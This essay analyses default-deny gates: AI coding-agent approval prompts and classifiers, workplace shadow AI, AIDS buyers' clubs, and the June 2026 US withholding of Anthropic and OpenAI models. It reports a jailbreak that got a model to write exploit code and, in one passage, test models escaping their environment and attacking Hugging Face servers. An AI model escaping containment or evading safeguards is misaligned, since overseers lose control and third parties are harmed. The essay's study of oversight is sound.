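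People who do this with an agent on their own computer aren't evading anyone, because they are the reviewers and have decided to stop reviewing. An employee who does it on a company computer may be overriding a decision that belongs to the employer. Anthropic's figures don't separate the two groups.

People who build these systems also work around denials, so ignorance of the risks can't be the whole explanation. Trębacz and colleagues describe three ways approval prompts made OpenAI's own agent less safe. Frustrated users switched to a mode with no sandbox, wrote overly broad rules, or approved commands they didn't fully understand. The "sizable minority" of OpenAI staff who allowed every Python command had written overly broad rules. OpenAI gives no percentage, so nobody can compare its staff with Anthropic's customers.

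Kai Zhou, a programmer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, responded much as Kirlappos and colleagues describe. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that engineers at Nuro hated the approval prompts, but the company considered skipping the checks too dangerous. Zhou therefore began building his own filter, in which a small model approved the routine 90% or so of actions and a person reviewed anything sensitive. He dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode, which does a similar job. Anthropic published this account to promote auto mode and presumably chose a happy customer, but it is a plausible example of someone who objected to the waiting rather than to review itself.

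Auto mode also closes the largest gap by ignoring standing permissions broad enough to run arbitrary code, because these would let commands skip the classifier. Narrower permissions stay in force, and the broad ones apply again when the user switches to another mode.

### Unapproved AI at work

Ordinary employees also use AI in ways their employers forbid. The largest survey on the subject is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by University of Melbourne researchers working with the consulting firm KPMG. It covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, who were part of a sample of over 48,000 people surveyed between November 2024 and January 2025 (Desmarais, 2025, for Euronews).

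Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 58% of employees surveyed intentionally used AI at work, and 31% did so at least weekly. Almost half of employees admitted to using it in ways that broke company policy, such as uploading sensitive company information to free public tools, and 57% hid their use and presented AI-generated work as their own.

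Those two results describe different behaviour. An employee may hide permitted use to get the credit or avoid looking lazy, which isn't a workaround. The survey also counts one careless upload the same as daily use of a forbidden tool. But people tend to under-report their own rule-breaking, and employers don't seem to have better numbers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a review of 107 studies of unofficial technology at work, which concluded that heads of IT vastly underestimate how much of it there is.

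Most employees reported gains in efficiency and access to information, but some have a stronger motive. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) is an interview study of software professionals who are blind or have low vision. For some of them, AI does work that would otherwise take many extra steps, such as retrieving a chat message during a meeting while colleagues wait. Under a ban, they had to choose between breaking the rule and being slower than their colleagues, and three used AI anyway. One participant, who sometimes supervises other employees, had ignored a few violations and expected to keep doing so as long as people used AI responsibly.

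A uniform ban therefore uses up much more of some people's compliance budgets than others'. The employer may not know this, particularly if employees would have to disclose a disability to explain why they need an exception.

Granting an exception for an AI tool can keep confidential files out of public services, but it doesn't make employees check the tool's answers. In the Melbourne figures, 66% of employees relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

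### The AIDS buyers' clubs

AIDS patients in the 1980s had a far more urgent reason to avoid a gatekeeper. Many could expect to live only a year or two. The FDA approved AZT, the first drug against HIV, in March 1987, but it was toxic and expensive, and its benefit often didn't last. Patients in New York, San Francisco, Dallas and other American cities organised buyers' clubs, which supplied members with drugs that the FDA had not approved.

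In July 1988 the FDA announced that it would let patients bring in small amounts of unapproved drugs for their own use, generally up to three months' supply, if a doctor was responsible for their treatment. It did not try to eliminate the clubs, but the drugs remained unapproved, and it could still act against fraud, commercial promotion or a product it thought dangerous. In effect, the FDA kept default-deny for sellers and tolerated a limited exception for patients.

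The FDA also created official ways for patients to get drugs sooner. A 1987 rule made it easier for companies to give experimental drugs to seriously ill patients outside a trial. In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign of benefit, such as a change in a blood test, while the company tests whether patients do better. These changes can't be credited to the clubs alone, because AIDS activists were also protesting, including outside the FDA's headquarters in October 1988.

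Some of the clubs' drugs were good and some were not. They imported fluconazole, which treats a fungal form of meningitis that killed many AIDS patients, before the FDA approved it in 1990. They also supplied dextran sulfate, one of the most popular drugs of the period, which turned out to be little use as a pill because the gut absorbs hardly any of it. In early 1992 some clubs were selling an unofficial version of the HIV drug ddC, and FDA tests found that the dose varied widely between capsules. The FDA approved the manufacturer's version that June.

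Demand for a forbidden drug showed how badly patients needed a treatment, but not whether the FDA was wrong about that drug, since patients sought out both fluconazole, which worked, and dextran sulfate, which didn't. Even when the drug was good, patients who worked around a denial could lose the quality control that comes with an official supply, as they did with the ddC capsules.

### One exception from start to finish

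Security teams can plan their exceptions in advance, unlike the FDA, which improvised its exception under pressure. Application whitelisting lets a computer run only the programs on a list. NIST's guidance recommends starting it in a monitoring mode, in which the software records what it would have blocked but lets everything run. The security team can then find the programs people need and add them to the list before enforcement starts, so fewer people are blocked on the first day.

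A list of approved capabilities can't anticipate everything, so people also need a way to request exceptions, which are recorded, limited permissions to do something the default forbids. The following example is invented, but its steps are standard practice.

A coding agent at a payroll company finds that a bug has stored the wrong tax code for 1,200 people. To correct the records, the agent needs a day of write access to the production database, the live one that customers depend on, but its account can only read it.

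The agent can draft the request, but a named owner, in this case an engineer called Priya, must answer for the result. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at Gusto making the same point about his own agent, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." The request is for permission to change only one column of one table, between nine on Tuesday morning and nine on Wednesday.

She also has to give a reason. "Needed for agent work" would fit any request, so she describes the bug, the number of records, and why correcting them by hand would take too long. The reviewer can then compare the reason with the permission requested. If the reason involves one column and the request covers the whole database, one of them is wrong.

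The exception removes a protection, so Priya proposes others to compensate. She will back up the table, run the correction on a copy first, and keep a log of every change. The agent's temporary account won't be able to delete records, and the database will reject any batch that changes more than 1,200 rows. The person responsible for the database, not Priya, decides whether these protections are enough.

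The row limit matters more for an agent than for a person, because a one-day time limit alone restricts an agent much less. Someone who types each correction can make relatively few in a day, but an agent that acts every ten seconds can take 8,640 actions, and one badly written command can change every row in the table.

The account expires automatically at nine on Wednesday. Priya compares the log with the request and finds that the only changes were to 1,200 tax codes. The security team reviews all its exceptions every month or quarter to find any that should have ended and to see which requests keep coming back. If the tax-code bug recurs every month, the company should fix it or build a permanent, narrow tool for correcting the codes.

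Some problems can't wait for approval. If the payroll run fails at three in the morning, the engineer on duty uses an emergency account that gives immediate access. Opening it alerts other people, and the system records everything the engineer does. The next day, a colleague reads the record and decides whether the emergency was real and the actions were reasonable, and the team changes the account's password. Emergency access briefly replaces default-deny with default-allow, but only for a known person who expects to explain their actions. It stops being an exception if people use it every week or nobody reads the record.

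Exceptions can also make review stricter. Vorwerck reports that Chad Kunsman, the Gusto engineer quoted above, normally lets auto mode review his agent's actions, but switches out of auto mode and checks each action himself when the agent works on live systems.

### Exceptions that never end or come too late

If a security team grants five one-day exceptions every working week and they expire on time, about one is open on a given working day. If none expires, 260 are open after a year, and each gives an attacker or a malfunctioning agent another way in. Nobody notices, because an exception that stays open too long doesn't inconvenience whoever holds it.

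In the study by Kirlappos and colleagues, 19 employees were worried about how the company managed access rights. One said that five or six people who had left the company, or moved elsewhere in it, still had a password. A standing permission in a coding agent has the same weakness if it has no expiry date. A user may grant it for one afternoon's work, and it may still be in force a year later on a different project.

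Another employee in the study described a new colleague who got access to the systems he needed about four months after joining, when he was about to leave. His team had found an unofficial solution in the meantime. The process's records might still show the approval as a success, although it came too late to be much use to him.

A slow process also makes people ask for more access than they need. If approval takes three days and the job takes an hour, a sensible engineer asks for a month of access to avoid applying again. The permission is then open for about 720 hours to cover one hour of work. The reviewer may think the engineer is greedy and examine the next request more carefully, which slows the process further.

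If approval is easy, a reviewer may get so many requests that they develop approval fatigue and sign everything. The company then still does the paperwork of default-deny but is no better protected than it would be under default-allow. Exceptions work best when they are rare enough for someone to read each one, and a frequent exception usually means that the rule needs changing.

Password rules are an example of such a change. Many systems used to lock people out after three wrong attempts. A 2003 study of hundreds of users' login records recommended allowing ten, which would save people time. According to University College London's *Human-centred security policy*, British government guidance adopted this recommendation in 2015, and the research on the compliance budget and shadow security later informed further official advice. The university wrote the account to show the influence of its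 own research, but the account quotes the National Cyber Security Centre in support.

Employers can treat unofficial systems in a similar way. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes a study that followed 27 systems that employees had set up without approval. After discovering them, the organisations phased some out, replaced some, and kept others, to be managed by the IT department or the business team. This resembles an exception process, except that the reasons and safeguards come after the system is already in use. It depends on employees disclosing what they have built, and they have little reason to do so if they are usually punished for it.

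### Do workarounds prove that a gate is too strict?

A high rate of forbidden use can also mean that nobody enforces the rule, or even that there isn't one, so these figures don't all necessarily show that the rules were too strict.

In the Australian state of Victoria, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to draft a report for a court case. The department's review of the worker's unit found 100 cases over one year with signs that someone may have used ChatGPT for such documents (iTnews, *Vic case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report*). Nearly 900 of the department's employees, almost 13%, visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023.

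The department had no specific rules on generative AI tools and no technical controls on access to them, according to Simpson Grierson's *Workplace use of GenAI breaches privacy laws*. Its staff were therefore not working around a strict denial, although the department's 13% would look much like evasion in a survey. OVIC, the state's privacy regulator, ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection workers. The commissioner accepted that some uses of generative AI may be beneficial, but considered the privacy risks too great for such sensitive information.

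Stronger enforcement doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020), a research review, cites an influential 1990 study suggesting that stating penalties makes people follow security rules, but notes that later studies have challenged it. Kirlappos and colleagues point out that a company can't discipline most of its workforce, and that penalties it doesn't enforce won't deter anyone. Technical blocks can stop a practice completely, but they cause resentment and lost work.

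It is better to ask whether total harm is lower with the gate than without it, counting both the workarounds and the work the gate prevents. Suppose that without a rule, 1,000 employees would put client documents into a free chatbot, each causing $200 of expected harm a year through leaks, or $200,000 in total. After a ban, 600 stop and 400 continue in secret. Secret use is more dangerous because nobody can advise these employees or clean up after a leak. If that doubles the harm per person, the 400 cause $160,000 of harm. The ban still reduces total harm by a fifth, even though 40% of the employees ignore it.

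If secrecy triples the harm per person, the total rises to $240,000 and the ban has made matters worse. In general, a ban reduces the harm from leaks only if

w × k < 1

where w is the share of people who carry on despite the ban and k is the factor by which secrecy multiplies the harm each of them does. In the first case w × k is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and in the second it is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

The 600 who obeyed also lost the use of AI. If it would have saved each of them $100 worth of work a year, the ban costs another $60,000, which brings the total in the first case to $220,000, slightly worse than no ban. If it would have saved each of them only $50 worth, the total is $190,000 and the ban is worth having. The same number of people break the rule either way, so counting them doesn't show whether the ban is worth having.

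The company could also provide a chatbot that properly protects client documents, rather than choosing between a ban and no rule. Suppose 900 people use it, at $50 of expected harm each, and 100 keep using the secret one, at $400 each. The expected harm falls to $85,000, and nobody loses the benefit of AI. To find the net saving, the company has to subtract the price of the service and check how many people really switched.

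The surveys provide almost none of the numbers this comparison needs. The Melbourne study can't show how many employees obeyed a ban they would otherwise have ignored, and Anthropic's settings data can't show what harm the standing permissions led to. An employer could learn more by examining a sample of what people did through workarounds. If most of it was safe and useful, the rule was probably too strict, and if much of it was dangerous, enforcement was probably too weak. The employer should also ask people who never broke the rule what they gave up.

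Another test is to offer a faster official route and see whether people take it. Claude Code's auto mode is one such route. In June, users had to turn it on themselves, and a quarter of interactive sessions still began with checks off. In August, it became the default for most subscribers. If the share of sessions with checks off now falls well below 25%, that would suggest that many of these users didn't object to review itself, although some of the drop could come from people who keep whatever mode a program starts in.

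## What happened when the US government withheld two AI models in June 2026?

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and a government request led OpenAI to limit the release of three more. These cases are the best evidence so far of the drawbacks of applying default-deny review to a whole model. People can work around a permission prompt or an employer's ban on chatbots, but when a company withdraws a model that runs only on its own servers, they can only switch to a different model.

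### The order, the release and the letter

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system for reviewing the most capable models before release. The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing covers only its section on frontier models. A later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including export control.

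Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. The two are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work.

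At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. This is a private notice that one company now needs a licence for something it could previously do freely. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic needed a licence before any export or transfer of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, even its own foreign employees. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Lutnick used this one to move two products that were already in use from default-allow to default-deny.

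He did not restrict American users, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit seeking government records, puts the compliance deadline at ninety minutes, while Anthropic says the order took effect immediately. With a few weeks' notice, the company might have built a nationality check and kept serving its American customers.

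### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Reuters reporting cited by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Anthropic learned from conversations with US officials that they had heard about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and for one of them it had also written code showing how to exploit it.

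Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and other less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Kimi K2.7 is a Chinese open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters and run it. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the exploit code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, an attacker could do what the Amazon researchers had done just as well without Fable 5.

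The government may still have had reason to worry. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 had the same abilities behind its safeguards. A small gap in those safeguards could indicate a larger one. Anthropic's comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers got out of the model, so it doesn't rule out that someone else would have got more.

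Anthropic's answer to that worry is that its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a margin around the dangerous ones. By its account, the Amazon technique unblocked only requests within this margin. Outside testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), consider the safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is hard to check because officials reportedly told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the executive order into effect (Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal).

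Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, defended the letter before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that a member asked him whether Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter by raising concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny this. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Outsiders can't weigh that evaluation against Anthropic's tests without seeing it.

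Kessler also said that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they don't have to approve a letter that imposes a licence requirement. The government could therefore impose the denial with less review than it would normally give a request to lift it.

The legal basis was uncertain too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the US, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's parameters or code.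 The bureau has also classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic has often complained about. The essay argues that this reply is weak, because the rules don't treat showing a finished program to a foreigner in the US as an export, even though an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. A company called Legion Legaltech made similar arguments in a lawsuit it filed on 23 June.

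### How the two models came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Reddie (2026) notes that the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fortune reported that his letter didn't mention any change for Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The public had been able to use it for three days before losing access for nineteen. At the end of June, Anthropic was still arranging access to Mythos 5 for other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

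Anthropic made some concessions, promising designated government partners expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help with testing. Some of this continued work that was nearly two years old. Lutnick used the language an official would use for a licence, writing that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

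Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The company concedes that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When a Fable 5 request is blocked, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead. CyberScoop expected the change to make defensive security work with Fable 5 even harder. Some of the harm to users therefore continued after 1 July, because the classifier wrongly blocks individual requests. If Anthropic is right that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, blocking those extra requests adds little safety.

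### GPT-5.6 and the twenty companies

OpenAI's case began before Anthropic's had ended. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", The Decoder reported.

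The preview opened on 26 June to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions (Quartz, 2026).

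When the limits ended on 8 July, a White House official denied that the government had cleared anything. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies. This is formally correct, but Kessler told Congress the same month that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the executive order. A company that hears both statements would be unwise to rely on the White House's. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the export controls an implicit threat to every later release. OpenAI described its decision as the best way to reach a broad launch quickly, which doesn't rule out that it was also influenced by what happened to Anthropic.

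OpenAI complied but objected to the process, writing that such limits keep the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders, and should not become the long-term default. GPT-5.6 came in three versions, and the restriction covered more than the most powerful one. OpenAI describes the middle version, Terra, as performing about as well as the existing GPT-5.5 at half the price, so for many customers waiting for Terra, the delay mainly meant paying more for similar work. But the government had a reason to look at all three versions, since OpenAI reported strong improvements in cyber capabilities in each.

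The limited preview also had some value because OpenAI used it to test whether its new safeguards would get in the way of legitimate work. A company might reasonably choose a staged release for that purpose without any government request, but twenty hand-picked companies are a narrow sample of future users.

### What is known about the costs

Anthropic says Fable 5 had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people. They kept access to all of Anthropic's other models, so for nineteen days each of them lost whatever advantage Fable 5 had over their next choice. For someone drafting emails, this was probably close to nothing. A company that had spent the first three days moving a difficult project to Fable 5 would have lost much more. Anthropic's accounts include no estimate of the total loss and no figures for lost revenue.

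The evidence on security work is expert opinion. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist known for setting up programmes that reward people for reporting software flaws, judged that the controls harmed US cybersecurity. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allied countries' cyber capabilities as "stunted by the loss". The reasoning is sound, because every vulnerability that a defender would have found with Mythos 5 during those weeks stayed open longer. But few organisations had the model, and they had used it for only three days. Those that already had its predecessor, Mythos Preview, could presumably go back to it, since the order didn't cover Anthropic's other models. The controls therefore probably harmed defenders, but less than losing an established tool would have.

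Customers may also have moved to other suppliers. A business that suddenly lost access to a model on a Friday evening has good reason to keep a second one ready, perhaps an open-weight model that nobody can switch off remotely. None of the official or company accounts include data on whether customers moved, and the effect would be hard to measure even with complete data. Three days of launch-week traffic is a poor baseline, customers who switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 stayed with Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 arrived in the middle of the period. The most useful evidence would come from services that pass requests on to many companies' models, which could compare customers who had used Fable 5 with similar customers who hadn't.

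Other predictions have fared badly or remain open. Anthropic warned on 12 June that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all frontier developers. Releases continued, but the government didn't apply that standard to everyone, so the warning was never tested. Christopher Padilla, a former export control official quoted by CyberScoop, said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". If such risks put off investors or foreign customers, the effect would take years to appear and would be hard to separate from other changes in the industry.

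### What the pause may have prevented

The direct benefit of the pause depends on what attackers could have done with Fable 5 during those nineteen days that they couldn't have done with another model. Anthropic's tests suggest that the Amazon technique would have given them very little extra, and nobody knows how much unreported techniques would have added. The pause also gave Anthropic and the government time to study the problem, although they could have done most of that work with the model still on sale.

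Even a small reduction in risk could have justified the pause. Suppose ten million people each lost $1 worth of help a day for nineteen days, or $190 million in total. The pause would break even if it made a $10 billion cyberattack 1.9 percentage points less likely, or a $100 billion attack 0.19 points less likely. These figures are invented, but they show why the two sides can disagree about the same jailbreak. No test of a model's safeguards can measure a change of 0.19 points in the chance of a disaster, so the conclusion depends heavily on what people believed beforehand.

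The pause may also have had indirect benefits. Developers now have a stronger reason to show the government their models early, and Anthropic has begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. The June dispute was partly about the first criterion, and the two sides had no agreed way to settle it. With a common scale, officials could have classed the Amazon report as minor or serious and said why.

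### The framework that followed

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August and declined to publish it, though an official acknowledged that it wasn't classified. Outsiders know about it only from the executive order and from people who attended briefings.

Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of cyber capabilities. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order counts the 30 days from the release to partners, though news reports often say they are counted from public release. Partners had GPT-5.6 to themselves for 12 days. If the same happened after a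 full 30 days of government access, the public would wait 42 days.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an August report on the framework's contents, adds that the model stays in a high-security environment during the review, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who uses it. Several officials take part in the review, rather than a single agency. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either, so a company whose model is slightly behind the leaders can't easily tell whether it should apply. Semafor reported that people in the industry feared that firms the government hadn't briefed might not take part because they knew too little about the framework. This secrecy also favours the large developers that were briefed.

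Axios and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) both report that the framework exempts open-weight models. This is odd from a safety point of view. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a review can stop it from spreading only if it happens before release. Users can also remove the model's safeguards.

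Two practical arguments support the exemption. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where American reviewers have no authority, so reviewing only American open models would delay them without keeping such models away from attackers. The most capable models are also closed, and a reviewer with limited time may want to start with those. But if open models reach the level that worried the government in June, the second argument no longer holds. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was already considering an extension to open models.

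As of December 2026, the June export controls have long since ended, and both companies have released newer models. On 30 September six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a joint commitment with the White House to independent audits and strong internal controls. The commitment gives the government no formal veto, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as self-regulation. The framework was still unpublished when Conner (2026) reviewed it in October in *The Many Open Questions*, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Protect Democracy had asked the agencies for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, and went to court on 1 September when they produced nothing.

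### Would an FDA for AI work better?

Some complaints about June concern how the government acted, and a proper licensing law could address them. Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most capable models. On the day it received the letter, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wants the government to have the power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review, and concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

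*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by the FDA historian Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, defines approval regulation as required experiments plus a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. The June directive required a licence but no experiments. Anthropic didn't know what evidence would get its models back, whereas a drug company knows roughly which trials the FDA expects.

Carpenter and Ezell warn that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier models. One difficulty is defining the product. The FDA approves a particular compound at a particular dose, and patients take that same version. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one model with different safeguards, and Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifier during the pause without changing the model. A regulator would have to decide whether that made it a new product. If it did, developers would need approval for constant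 small updates, as app developers do. If it didn't, a company could weaken the safeguards after approval. OpenAI conceded in its GPT-5.6 announcement that benchmarks can't cover every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools.

They also point to deep uncertainty about the harms. Montazerhodjat and Lo's calculation for drug trials needed a base rate and a figure for the harm per patient, both of which can be estimated from experience with medicines. For a frontier model, nobody knows the chance of catastrophic misuse or has a complete list of the possible harms. Testers can measure whether a model finds vulnerabilities, but the harm also depends on who uses the model and how well others defend themselves, so a regulator could demand ever more tests and still be unable to estimate it.

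An AI model can also harm people who never used it, for example through a cyberattack, and the harm can continue because stolen or published parameters can be copied indefinitely. A painkiller, by comparison, mostly injures the people who take it, and the injuries stop soon after they quit. Small trials of AI models are therefore less informative, because the danger may appear only when many people have access. Responsibility is divided among the developer, the companies that host or adapt the model, and the people who build products with it, so it isn't obvious who should apply for approval.

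The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large AI companies, argues in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that approval suits applications better than the base models underneath them. An application has a stated purpose, so a reviewer can test how well it serves that purpose. If the software reads chest X-rays, for example, the reviewer can compare its mistakes with those of doctors and decide how many are acceptable. A reviewer of a base model would have to consider everything anyone might do with it.

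Reviewing applications makes sense for hospitals, banks and employers, but it doesn't address the danger that worried the government in June. It would miss someone who uses a base model directly to break into a power company. It also requires many more decisions than reviewing base models, and Apple's experience suggests how quickly these can accumulate. The two approaches could coexist, with a short review of base models for a few severe dangers and a separate review of applications in sensitive fields.

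The case for mandatory review is broader than the June episode. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) argues that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and that its abilities can spread quickly to others. The paper proposes registration and safety standards, with licences as one way to enforce the standards. If harm is hard to reverse, suing a developer afterwards is a poor substitute for checking the model beforehand, particularly if the damage exceeds what the company could pay.

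Requiring a licence also changes what companies find out before launch. Without that requirement, a developer that spends an extra month looking for dangers loses a month of sales to a rival that doesn't. If both need the same evidence before they can sell anything, the careful developer no longer loses those sales. Drug companies run expensive trials largely because the FDA won't approve their products without them. This benefit depends on the regulator knowing which tests are worth requiring, so Carpenter and Ezell suggest learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests.

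The differences between AI models and medicines don't all count against review. Uncertainty about harm is no reason to assume that the harm is small. And because a cyberattack hurts people who never chose to use the model, customers' own caution protects people less than it does with medicines, which strengthens the case for having someone else check. The strongest practical objection is that a gatekeeper might delay many safe models to catch a few dangerous ones, as happened with drugs after 1962. Defenders can answer that a delay of weeks does much less harm than a delay of years, provided that reviews stay that short.

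A review before release can come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy cites an independent investigation that found about 1,200 agents coordinating on an unsanctioned message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. Requiring a licence to sell the models would not have prevented this, because OpenAI was not yet selling them. The closer parallel in drug law is the 1962 requirement that companies get the FDA's agreement before they test a drug on people. A similar rule for AI would require approval for some experiments inside the laboratory, and denials would block some safety research.

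## What error rates justify denying an agent a capability by default?

A gatekeeper deciding about experiments in a laboratory, or about commands on a programmer's laptop, can allow every request of that kind, deny every one, or pay for a review of each. The cheapest policy depends on six quantities:

- p is the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful.
- H is the average harm from a false approval.
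- B is the average value lost through a false denial.
- a is the reviewer's false denial rate, the share of safe requests it refuses.
- m is the reviewer's false approval rate, the share of harmful requests it approves.
- c is the cost of one review, including the wait.

| Policy | Average cost per request |
|---|---|
| Allow everything | pH |
| Deny everything | (1 − p)B |
| Review everything | pmH + (1 − p)aB + c |

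Allowing every request lets through all the harmful ones, and denying every request loses the value of all the safe ones. A reviewer will still allow some harmful requests and deny some safe ones, and someone has to pay for the review.

If no reviewer is available, denying is cheaper than allowing when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

p > B/(B + H)

If a false approval does as much damage as a false denial, the gatekeeper should deny only requests that are more likely harmful than not. If a false approval does 99 times as much damage, the gatekeeper should deny any request with more than a 1 in 100 chance of being harmful. Denying everything can therefore be right even if almost every request is safe, so showing that 98% of the refused requests were harmless doesn't by itself show that refusing them was a mistake.

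### A worked example

This example assumes that one request in 1,000 is harmful (p), that a false denial loses 1 unit of value (B), and that a false approval does 2,000 units of harm (H). Nobody has measured p, B or H for a real agent. If a unit is ten minutes of a programmer's time, a false approval does harm equal to about two months of full-time work, which might be spent rebuilding a damaged database. The example also assumes, for now, that reviews take no time or money (c = 0).

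The threshold is 1/2,001, and the assumed base rate is about twice that. Without a reviewer, the gatekeeper should deny everything.

The next table uses the error rates from the earlier tests of Claude Code. The automated reviewer refuses 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of overeager ones. People reject 3% of prompts and miss 86.4% of dangerous commands.

| Policy, per 1,000 requests | Harm from false approvals | Value lost to false denials | Total |
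|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Person answering prompts | 1,728 | 30 | 1,758 |
| Deny everything | 0 | 999 | 999 |
| Automated reviewer | 340 | 4 | 344 |

Asking a person is worse than denying everything, because the person lets most of the harm through. The 3% rejection rate covers all prompts, but the rate for safe prompts is nearly the same when 999 in 1,000 are safe. Even if the person never refused a safe request, the loss would be 1,728.

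In this example, people would have to catch a little over half of the dangerous requests to do better than a flat denial, and about 84% to match the automated reviewer.

The two reviewers' miss rates come from different tests, so the comparison is rough. On the commands the testers saw, the automated reviewer missed 11%. Using that rate would reduce its total from 344 to about 224.

The automated reviewer saves 655 units per 1,000 requests compared with denying everything, before counting the reviews themselves, so it is worth having as long as each review uses less than 0.655 units. If a unit is ten minutes, that is about six and a half minutes per request, far more than a check by a model should take.

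### When is a flat denial cheaper than review?

A flat denial costs the same however dangerous the harmful requests are, while the cost of a reviewer's misses grows with H. With free reviews, the two policies cost the same when

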